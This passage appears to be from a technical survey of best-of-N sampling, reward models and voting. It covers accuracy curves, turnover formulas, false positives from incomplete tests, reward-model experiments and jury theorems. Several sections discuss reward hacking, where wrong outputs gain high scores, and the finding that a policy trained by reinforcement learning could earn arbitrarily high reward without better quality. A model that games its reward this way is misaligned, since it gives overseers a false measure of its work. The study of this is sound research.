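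Going from N = 1 to N = 2 raises the probability of success if the pairwise accuracy A is above one half and lowers it if A is below. For normal scores, A is above one half exactly when correct samples have the higher mean. Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns by combining the direction of this first change with the limit as N grows.

| First step | Limit | Typical curve | Condition for normal scores |
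|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | Rises throughout | μ_c > μ_w and σ_c ≥ σ_w |
| Down | 1 | Falls, then rises | μ_c < μ_w and σ_c > σ_w |
| Up | 0 | Rises, then falls | μ_c > μ_w and σ_c < σ_w |
| Down | 0 | Falls throughout | μ_c < μ_w and σ_c ≤ σ_w |

The third pattern is called reward hacking. Correct samples score higher on average, so choosing between a few samples helps. But the scores of wrong samples vary more, so in a large batch the highest score tends to belong to a wrong one. The first step and the limit do not determine the whole curve, because with less regular score distributions accuracy could rise and fall several times between them.

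### Where the curve turns

For the third pattern, Yano and colleagues estimate when wrong samples catch up by setting the two typical top scores equal: μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n). Solving for n gives the turnover

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With a difference of 1 between the means, n* is about 23 if the standard deviations differ by 0.4, about 260 if they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. In the last case, nobody sampling a few hundred answers would see the decline. Because n* is so sensitive to the standard deviations, small errors in measuring them make estimates of n* unreliable.

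The formula gives the scale of the best N, not its exact value, as Yano and colleagues point out. In their simulations with normally distributed scores, it closely matched the N at which success was highest, but it does not always do so. With p = 0.3, means of 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1 for correct samples and 1.4 for wrong ones, success peaks at about 47% near N = 8, well before the turnover at N = 23. One reason is that the formula does not include p. Here wrong samples are more than twice as common as correct ones, so they have more chances to produce the top score. The turnover is still the basis of a rule for deciding when to stop sampling, which a later section covers.

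### Why usable batches often end up in between

According to the tail-ratio theorem, success can level off anywhere between 0 and 1. For normal scores, it tends to 0 or 1 unless correct and wrong samples have identical score distributions. The two results are consistent because normal scores have a tail ratio of infinity when success tends to 1 and of zero when it tends to 0. Reward models differ in how large N must be before the limit matters. The next table compares three reward models. In all three, p is 0.3, correct samples score 1 higher on average than wrong ones, and correct samples' scores have a standard deviation of 1.

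| Score distributions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential noise, β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Normal, wrong samples' spread 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |

At N = 2, the exponential case is the most accurate because it has the highest pairwise accuracy. By N = 10, the normal case with equal spreads is more accurate than the exponential case. Neither normal case is close to its limit even at N = 1,000. With equal spreads, best-of-N needs about six million samples to succeed 99% of the time, compared with 13 for a perfect reward model.

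With a perfect reward model, the probability of failure is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. The gap below a verifier's precision ceiling also shrinks exponentially. Yano and colleagues show that convergence is much slower when scores are normally distributed. If correct samples have the larger spread, so that r = σ_c/σ_w exceeds 1, the probability of failure falls roughly as N^−(r² − 1), apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of N. With r = 1.2 the exponent is 0.44, so this term alone divides the probability of failure by about 2.75 for every tenfold increase in N. The 0.44 comes from a direct calculation in the appendix, while an approximation based on extreme-value theory gives the exponent as 2(r − 1), or 0.40.

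Yano and colleagues describe the convergence for normal scores as polynomial, meaning that failure falls as a power of N. With equal spreads, however, r² − 1 is zero and the power of N disappears. Writing δ for the difference between the means divided by the common standard deviation, their own formula then reduces to

1 − P_N ≈ ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−δ√(2 ln N) − δ²/2).

The failure probability falls more slowly than any power of N. The formula is accurate only when N is extremely large. With δ = 1, p = 0.3 and N = 1,000, it gives a failure probability of 3%, but the true value is about 8%.

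A curve that looks flat at N = 100 may therefore have reached its limit, still be rising slowly, or be about to fall. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N are generally not enough to determine which. For sampling until acceptance, they show that any accuracies observed up to a given budget are consistent with some reward models whose accuracy tends to 0 and others whose accuracy tends to 1. If the ROC curve is concave, a stricter threshold never lowers precision, so accuracy cannot decline. But if accuracy was still rising at that budget, its limit can be anywhere from the accuracy already reached up to 1. They find that extrapolating best-of-N from small batches is impossible for the same reason.

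Suppose one sample in a million is wrong but scores above every correct one. A batch of 1,000 contains such a sample less than 0.1% of the time, so measured accuracy would barely change, yet accuracy tends to 0 as N grows. The strict limit is of little use for a real language model. A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts, so unless there is a tie for the top score, accuracy tends to 1 if the highest-scoring text is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. No one will ever draw enough samples to find that text. At the values of N people use, the informative quantity is the share of correct samples within roughly the top 1/N of scores, the range a batch of that size can reach. The tail-ratio formula describes a plateau well when this share stays nearly constant over a wide range of high scores.

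### Heavy-tailed errors

Exponential and normal noise are two cases of a more general rule. Suppose a correct sample's score is 1 plus random noise, a wrong sample's score is the noise alone, and the noise follows the same distribution for both. The tail ratio is then the limit, for very large x, of

P(noise > x − 1) / P(noise > x).

For normal noise the ratio grows without bound, because each equal step up reduces the probability of exceeding that level by a larger factor than the last. For exponential noise it is constant. For *heavy-tailed* noise, whose extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, it usually approaches 1. For instance, if the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x², a lead of 1 makes a correct sample only 2% more likely than a wrong one to exceed 100. As N grows under such noise, the success rate first rises above p, since correct samples still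 outscore wrong ones in most pairs. It then returns to p in the limit, because the lead becomes negligible compared with the errors that produce the highest scores.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for outputs that vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. The paper models the reward as true quality plus an error independent of quality, and considers only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the outputs that pass approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the outputs that pass grows without limit as the threshold rises.

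Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to earn high rewards and penalise it for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when errors are heavy-tailed, because some trained models could earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original and no improvement in output quality.

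Heavy tails harm best-of-N only because the error is added to quality. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so the shape of their distribution doesn't matter by itself. For example, replacing every score r with e^r makes normally distributed scores heavy-tailed, but leaves the top sample in every batch and the tail ratio unchanged. Yano and colleagues likewise note that best-of-N can keep improving when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed, if correct samples dominate among the highest scores.

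Light tails give no guarantee unless the error is also independent of quality, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge "seems to be violated in practice". In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but very high rewards come almost entirely from these middling outputs, so the best outputs are unlikely to be selected. As N grows, the quality of the selected output tends to 1 instead of increasing without bound. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better of the middling outputs need a smaller error to reach a given reward.) Similarly, in the normal case where wrong samples have the larger spread, all the tails are light, but success tends to 0 because the errors are larger for wrong samples.

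Kwa and colleagues also looked at actual reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. An automated search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is some evidence against heavy-tailed errors, although they caution that more powerful searches might find higher scores. It doesn't show whether best-of-N with such a model would tend towards right or wrong answers, because that depends on how the scores of correct and wrong samples differ at the high end, which can't be seen in a distribution of all scores together.

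## How does accuracy change with N in experiments?

Early experiments found very different curves of accuracy against N. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter verifier on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose until they sampled about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As they picked the sample with the highest proxy score from larger and larger sets, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose less and could eventually fall. In 2024 Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct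 sample, kept rising, while the accuracy of plurality voting and of selection by a reward model levelled off after a few hundred samples.

When a benchmark's accuracy levels off, further samples cost money but do no harm. The success rate can also fall on some questions and rise on others, so the benchmark average may go either way. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment the average fell, which means the losses outweighed the gains. The more recent experiments mostly found that accuracy levelled off, or that it fell only on some questions.

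### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured where the curves level off when the verifier is a set of unit tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few tests per task, and the later versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard of correctness, and collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false positive. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also drops the decimal part of each number. It passed because the original tests contain only whole numbers.

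Weaker models had lower precision ceilings. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong fell almost linearly as the model's single-sample accuracy rose, across several model families. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so no number of samples would let them catch up with these tests as the verifier. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The relationship was steeper on the 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

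When wrong answers are penalized, the average reward eventually falls with more attempts instead of levelling off. For each number of attempts K up to 200, Stroebl and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the selected passing program was correct, a penalty if it was wrong, and nothing if no program passed. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the samples and did not penalize computation. With a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero, meaning that the model should not attempt the tasks at all.

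Stroebl and colleagues conclude that the best number of attempts, K, is often below 10. The best K depends on the model and on the penalty, for which they had no real-world estimate. False positives rose sharply with K for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best K for those models was much higher when the penalty was low. They could not explain the difference. Without a penalty, the curve should not turn down, because once a program has passed, further attempts do not replace it.

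Later attempts produce more false positives because the tasks that still need an answer are increasingly the hard ones, even though each attempt is an independent draw from the same model. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the remaining 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

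| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unanswered | Wrong programs among those accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

Accuracy never falls as attempts are added. It rises from 56% with one attempt to 72% with unlimited attempts, but the share of tasks that end with a wrong program also rises, from 11% to 28%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making and a third is not. A user who deploys programs without reading them should stop after two attempts, while one who can easily discard bad programs would keep sampling.

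### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

In 2026 Iyengar reanalysed the released samples, covering 17 models on HumanEval+ and 10 on MBPP+. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its false positive rate was 0.97 on HumanEval+ and 0.95 on MBPP+, so stronger models had higher false positive rates. Three models on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, followed the same order. Iyengar described the result as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues had reported that weaker models produce more false positives.

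Both findings can be true because the rates have different denominators. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, called f in earlier sections. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time. Suppose also that the tests accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, the rates given earlier for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, 100 are correct and about 14 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Of 1,000 from the strong model, 850 are correct and about 47 wrong ones pass, so 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. The strong model still has the higher ceiling because it writes so few wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger share of them.

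Accuracy levels off at a much larger N when tests rarely accept wrong programs. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs against the public tests, which accept few wrong ones. When the mix of models was chosen for each budget, the success rate rose from 2.9% with a budget worth four samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to 15.3% with a budget worth 256. Most of the remaining failures were on problems that none of the models ever solved, so better selection could not fix them.

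For reward models, Iyengar refined the finding about stronger models. On MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models scored wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct above a fixed acceptance threshold more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a separate threshold for each base model, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to everything the stronger model wrote, right or wrong. Such a shift does not change which answer best-of-N selects, but it matters for methods that accept any answer above a fixed score.

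### Answers that appear only after many attempts

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in false positives in mathematics, using human graders. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. They then grouped problems by how many attempts it took to obtain both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

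| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Each percentage is the share of accepted solutions that the grader judged incorrect. With 100 solutions per group, the increase from 28% to 35% in the mathematicians' grades could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three times its standard error, and both language models' grades put the groups in the same order. The models also missed at least half of the faults that the mathematicians' grades imply. The group with two attempts excludes problems where both of the first two solutions passed, so 28% probably overstates the rate for easy problems.

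These results imply that a correct answer found on the seventh attempt is less likely to rest on sound reasoning than one found on the second, which matters to anyone who wants to read the solution or train on it. They do not imply that measured accuracy falls with N, because false positives here have the right final answer and a benchmark that checks only final answers would count them as successes. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, sampling 16 solutions per problem gave three times as many pairs as sampling two, but the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was slightly lower, at 20.7 against 21.7. False positives are one possible cause. They also propose that rare solutions require larger and less stable changes to the model.

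### Six reward models and 10,000 solutions per question

Yano and colleagues ran the largest test of reward models over a wide range of N. They scored samples released by Brown and colleagues, using six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. There are 10,000 samples for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school problems by Cobbe and colleagues), MATH, CodeContests and MiniF2F (formal proofs). For each N, they drew 1,000 batches of N solutions from each pool of 10,000 and recorded how often the top-scored solution was correct.

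They report exact accuracies for four of the reward models, both for all combinations and for a subset on which they identified reward hacking. The next table gives these accuracies in percent.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 512 | All, N = 8,192 | Subset, N = 32 | Subset, N = 512 | Subset, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
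| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 17.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 37.3 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 5.7 |

Average accuracy rose with every doubling of N for all four reward models, but a 256-fold increase in N added only 3 to 6 percentage points. On the subset, accuracy collapsed for three of the reward models and fell by about 7 points for the fourth. Yano and colleagues do not give the size of the subset, so the share of questions that lost accuracy is unknown. They report that reward hacking occurred particularly often with another reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

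Average accuracy on the subset falls partly because the subset contains only cases with reward hacking. Most of the fall also comes at values of N that few people would use. Between 32 and 512 samples, accuracy on the subset barely moved for the three Skywork models and dropped by less than 2 points for the fourth model. For the smallest Skywork model, the steepest fall was from 10.3% at N = 4,096 to 3.7% at N = 8,192. Batches of that size share most of their samples because they all come from the same pool of 10,000, and the result increasingly depends on whether the few top-scored solutions in that pool are correct.

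Yano and colleagues also compared the scores of correct and wrong solutions. They tabulated all six reward models on three combinations of a benchmark and a base model. Correct solutions had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and wrong ones had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B, the reward model with the mildest fall in the table above. For individual problems, the pattern was less uniform:

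| Higher mean | Larger variance | Share of cases | Accuracy if scores were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 71% | Rises, then falls |
| Correct | Correct | 18% | Rises throughout |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10% | Falls throughout |
| Wrong | Correct | 1% | Falls, then rises |

If the scores followed normal distributions, the success rate would eventually tend to zero in about 80% of cases. That is hard to reconcile with average accuracy that was still rising at N = 8,192. In some cases the turning point may be at a larger N, but the turnover formula from the previous section puts it near N = 13 when applied to the means and variances for RM-RB2 on MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pooled figures are only a rough guide to individual questions, but a decline that started so early on most of them should have been visible in the average.

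More likely, the extra variance of wrong solutions often comes from very low scores, which have no effect on best-of-N. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong solutions had a longer tail towards low values than towards high ones for all six reward models. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same was true for four of the six. The scores also didn't fit normal distributions well. When Pythia-12B, a weak base model, solved MATH problems, the Skywork 8B scores of its wrong solutions passed a standard test of fit to a normal distribution on only 9% of problems, and to a skewed normal distribution on 41%. A larger variance among wrong solutions is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and the spread of their high scores would be more informative.

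### Scores or votes on easy and hard questions

With many samples, plurality voting almost always succeeds if the base model's most common answer is correct and almost never if it is wrong. Best-of-N depends less on which answer is most common. With a reward model whose tail ratio is 5, best-of-N's success rate approaches 88% on an easy question with p = 0.6, so voting does better. On a harder question with p = 0.3, where one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, best-of-N's success rate approaches 68% and voting's approaches zero. If the wrong answers on the harder question were all different, the correct answer would be the most common even at 30%, and voting would again do better.

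This makes a rule such as "vote on easy questions and use scores on hard ones" unreliable. Hard benchmarks contain many questions on which the correct answer is still the most common one. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition-level problems and measured how much a vote among ten samples improved accuracy over a single answer produced without random sampling.

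| Benchmark | Single answer | Vote among 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 6.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 3.4 |
| s1K evaluation set | 34.6% | 46.1% | 11.5 |
| Minerva Math | 36.4% | 41.9% | 5.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4% | 52.1% | 11.7 |
| MATH-500 | 74.6% | 84.4% | 9.8 |

The largest gains were on benchmarks that were moderately difficult for this model. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gains there amount to one or two more correct answers. On the hardest problems, a model this small probably produces the correct answer too rarely for that answer to win a vote.

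Choosing by score did not clearly beat voting on the easier benchmarks either. Li and colleagues trained models by four different methods and reported both best-of-10 and a vote among ten samples on MATH and GSM8K. The two were within half a percentage point in seven of the eight comparisons, and the vote was ahead by 2.3 points in the eighth, on GSM8K. The figures come from separate sets of runs, so the small differences mean little.

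Hard questions weaken voting by making the correct answer less common, but they can also make the reward model's scores less reliable. Iyengar selected answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time for N between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that language-model judges accepted. On the harder GPQA questions, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% achieved with a single call to a judge. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiment, voting beat best-of-32 even on the hard AIME 2025 problems.

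## When is the most frequently selected answer correct although its probability is low?

With many samples, a majority vote returns the base model's most common answer. Best-of-N also has a most common answer. Over repeated runs, it selects each final answer z with probability π_N(z), and the answer it selects most often is the mode of the selection distribution π_N. If the correct answer has probability 0.43, best-of-N fails more often than it succeeds, but all the wrong answers share the other 0.57. As long as no single wrong answer reaches 0.43, the correct answer is the mode, and anyone who knew π_N could return it every time. Rakhsha and colleagues call this hypothetical procedure Oracle MoB. Their practical method, Majority-of-the-Bests (MoB), has to estimate π_N from a single batch.

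The correct answer only has to be more probable than each individual wrong answer. A probability above one half guarantees this, but a much lower one can be enough. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, the correct answer could be the most frequently selected with a probability barely above 10%.

### The weight of each answer at the top scores

The tail ratio c compares correct samples with all wrong ones. To find the mode, each final answer needs its own comparison. Let S_z(x) be the probability that a sample with final answer z scores above x. Among all samples that score above x, the share with final answer z is

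π_1(z) · S_z(x) / Σ_a π_1(a) · S_a(x),

where the sum runs over all final answers a. Now take any one answer as a reference and divide each S_a(x) by the reference answer's value. Suppose that these ratios approach limits as x approaches the highest possible score. The limit for answer z is its *tail weight* t_z, and for large N

π_N(z) → π_1(z) · t_z / Σ_a π_1(a) · t_a.

The choice of reference doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same factor. The formula follows from the tail-ratio limit, which Rakhsha and colleagues proved for any final answer against all the others. The tail ratio of answer z against the rest is t_z divided by the average weight of the other answers, with more common answers counting for more.

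In the limit, the correct answer is the mode exactly when its frequency times its weight, π_1 · t, is larger than the same product for every wrong answer. The next table shows π_N at large N for a question with five possible answers. All weights are 1 except those in the column headings.

| Final answer | Base model (π_1) | Correct answer has weight 3 | Correct answer has weight 1.8 | Correct answer and A both have weight 3 |
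|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 43% | 31% | 30% |
| Wrong answer A | 30% | 21% | 26% | 45% |
| Wrong answer B | 25% | 18% | 22% | 12.5% |
| Wrong answer C | 15% | 11% | 13% | 7.5% |
| Wrong answer D | 10% | 7% | 9% | 5% |

A plurality vote among many samples returns A, which is wrong. If the correct answer has weight 3, its probability times its weight is 0.60, twice the product for A, and the products for all answers add up to 1.40. Best-of-N then selects the correct answer 43% of the time and A, its most frequent error, 21% of the time. With weight 1.8, best-of-N is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, but the correct answer is still selected most often. The correct answer needs a weight above 1.5 to be selected most often and above 4 to be selected more than half the time. Between these values, best-of-N usually returns a wrong answer although its most frequent answer is right.

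A verifier that accepts 90% of correct samples and 30% of wrong ones produces the weights in the third column. Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer gives these percentages exactly, without taking a limit.

### Errors that are common and convincing

The last column of the table shows how the most frequently selected answer can be wrong. The base model already produces answer A, which is wrong, more often than any other answer, and in this column A's samples are as likely as correct ones to reach the top scores. As a result, A is selected 45% of the time and the correct answer 30%.

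In the last two columns, best-of-N succeeds almost equally often (31% and 30% of the time), and the tail ratios of correct to wrong samples are also close (1.8 and 1.7). Yet the most frequently selected answer is correct in one case and wrong in the other. A developer who recorded only whether each selected answer was correct could hardly tell the two cases apart. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that correctness labels alone generally don't determine how accurate a vote is, either, or how much it gains from more samples. One also has to know which answers agree, so an evaluation has to store the final answers.

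With only two possible answers, all errors agree. The correct answer is then the mode in the limit when cp is larger than 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + c).

When scores carry no information, the tail ratio c is 1 and the threshold is one half, as in an ordinary majority vote. When c is 2, the threshold falls to one third. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the same threshold for a weighted vote in which each correct sample counts twice. In the true-or-false example with exponential noise, where c = e^(1/β), the threshold is 27% for β = 1 and 38% for β = 2.

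Having more possible answers lowers the threshold if the errors are spread across them. If k − 1 wrong answers are equally common and the reward model scores them alike, the correct answer is selected most often when p exceeds 1/(1 + c(k − 1)). With ten options and c = 2, that is about 5%. If all errors fall on one of the nine wrong options, the threshold returns to 33%. Between these extremes, p and c alone do not determine whether the most frequently selected answer is correct.

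A convincing error does little harm if it is rare. In the first example, a wrong answer that the base model gives 2% of the time would need a weight above 30 to overtake the correct one. Most of Iyengar's judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, but that figure counts individual samples. If the accepted samples for a given problem all end in different numbers, the correct answer can still be the most frequently selected, but if they repeat the same mistake, it probably can't.

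### The mode depends on N

For finite N, the exact formula for best-of-N gives the probability of each answer if that answer's share and scores replace those of the correct samples. The mode can change as N grows. In the earlier example about Jeff and Brad, where the reward model always ranks the wrong answer 400 first, best-of-N returns 400 with probability 1 − 0.9^N and the correct answer, 80, with probability 0.9^N − 0.4^N. The correct answer is still more likely at N = 6, by 53% to 47%, but at N = 7 the wrong answer is more likely, by 52% to 48%, and choosing the mode would give 400 every time.

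When N = 1, the selected answers follow the base model's own distribution, π_1. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that choosing the mode of π_1 is plurality voting with unlimited samples. As N grows, the selection depends more on the scores and less on the base model's frequencies. At small N, a rarely sampled answer cannot be the most frequently selected, however high its score, because best-of-N can return only answers in the batch. For example, a correct answer with π_1 = 0.01 appears in fewer than 10% of batches of ten.

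The size of the weights also determines how much can be gained by choosing the mode. With normally distributed scores, one answer usually ends up with all the probability, so a single run already returns the mode. Choosing the mode makes a difference when several answers keep a substantial share of the probability at the N in use.

### When choosing the mode gains or loses

Choosing the mode raises the success probability to 1 on questions where the mode is correct and lowers it to 0 on all others, where best-of-N might have selected the correct answer by luck. The change in a benchmark's accuracy is therefore the share of questions whose mode is correct minus the accuracy of best-of-N. The following example has five questions, the first three of which have the distributions from the table above.

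| Question | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | Success when choosing the mode | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 100% | +57 |
| 2 | 31% | 26% | 100% | +69 |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 0% | −30 |
| 4 | 90% | 5% | 100% | +10 |
| 5 | 6% | 60% | 0% | −6 |
| Average | 40% | | 60% | +20 |

Now suppose that on each of the first two questions, one wrong answer is more common than the correct answer, by 50% to 42% on one question and 45% to 32% on the other. Best-of-N still has an accuracy of 40%, but choosing the most common answer is correct only on question 4, so its accuracy falls to 20%.

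Choosing the mode can't lower average accuracy relative to a single run if, across the benchmark, answers that best-of-N returns with probability q are correct in a share q of cases. The mode is then correct with probability equal to the largest value in π_N, and a single run with probability equal to the sum of the squared values, which is never larger. For the distribution of question 1, these probabilities are 43% for the mode and 28% for a single run. Choosing the mode can lower average accuracy only if the accuracy of the most frequently returned answers is far below the probability with which best-of-N returns them.

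Rakhsha and colleagues sorted mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro into 12 groups by the success rate of the base model, Gemma2-9B, and the pairwise accuracy of the reward model, ArmoRM. They compared a single run of best-of-m, for a batch size m below 128, with an estimate of the mode of π_m. The estimated mode improved on the single run most in groups where both models were fairly accurate, where they expected the correct answer to be the mode most often.

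*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which plain voting fails. If a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, the probability that a vote selects the correct answer falls from 45% towards zero as the number of samples grows. A reward model could reverse this outcome with very little information, since the correct answer leads once its weight per sample is more than 2.2% above the wrong answer's. The paper also proposes tournaments, which rely on a different condition. In the simplest, a language model compares two solutions at a time, and the probability of success tends to 1 if it picks the correct one more than half the time in every pairing of a correct and an incorrect solution. It then doesn't matter how common a wrong answer is, but even a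 rare one violates the condition if it usually wins its comparisons.

### How many runs reveal the mode

The most direct way to find the mode is to run best-of-N many times with fresh batches and take a plurality vote among the results. In question 1, where the correct answer is selected with probability 43% and the runner-up with 21%, a vote among 50 runs misses the mode 3% to 4% of the time. In question 2, where the top two answers are closer, at 31% and 26%, a vote needs about 700 runs to be as reliable.

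The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the lead, because random variation in the vote shares shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, derive this rate for a procedure that samples answers until one is clearly ahead, and note that no reliable procedure can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Two explicit bounds are available for the probability that a vote among K independent draws misses the mode. If there are k possible answers and the mode leads the runner-up by γ, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives

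(k − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2).

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, use a sharper bound that depends on the probabilities u and v of the top two answers:

(k − 1) · (1 − (√u − √v)²)^K.

To guarantee an error of at most 4% on question 1, the first bound requires about 200 runs and the second about 120. Both overestimate the number needed, since 50 runs are enough. The second bound also shows another benefit of scattered errors. For the same lead, the mode is easier to find when the top two answers are both uncommon. For example, a lead of 15% to 5% takes about a fifth as many runs as one of 55% to 45%.

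Fifty runs of best-of-64 would require 3,200 samples for one question. The method in the next section reuses a single batch instead.

### Jury theorems

The same mathematics has long been used to study voting. Condorcet's jury theorem, in its original form, concerns a choice between two options. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, results of this kind are the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

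*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality votes among any number of options. Even if jurors are right much less than half the time, the correct option is the most probable winner as long as each juror is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong option. Its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of jurors grows, and the paper includes some calculations of how quickly it rises. In best-of-N, each run can be treated as a juror.

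| Each voter's probabilities (correct option first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | about 1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 | about 1 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.407 |

Each entry is the probability that the correct option wins outright, so a tie counts as a failure. Voters who are right 35% of the time do better as a group than voters who are right 40% of the time, because their errors are split among four wrong options, which gives the correct option a larger lead. In the last row, the correct option has almost no lead, and a group of 301 voters still fails more than half the time.

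Critics of jury theorems most readily question the assumption that votes are independent, since human jurors hear the same arguments. Repeated runs of best-of-N on a fixed question are independent because the base model draws every sample separately. But the runs share the base model's tendencies and the reward model's mistakes, which shape π_N, and more runs can't correct them. If a wrong answer is the most probable one under π_N, a larger vote makes that answer more likely to win.

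### The ceiling on plurality voting

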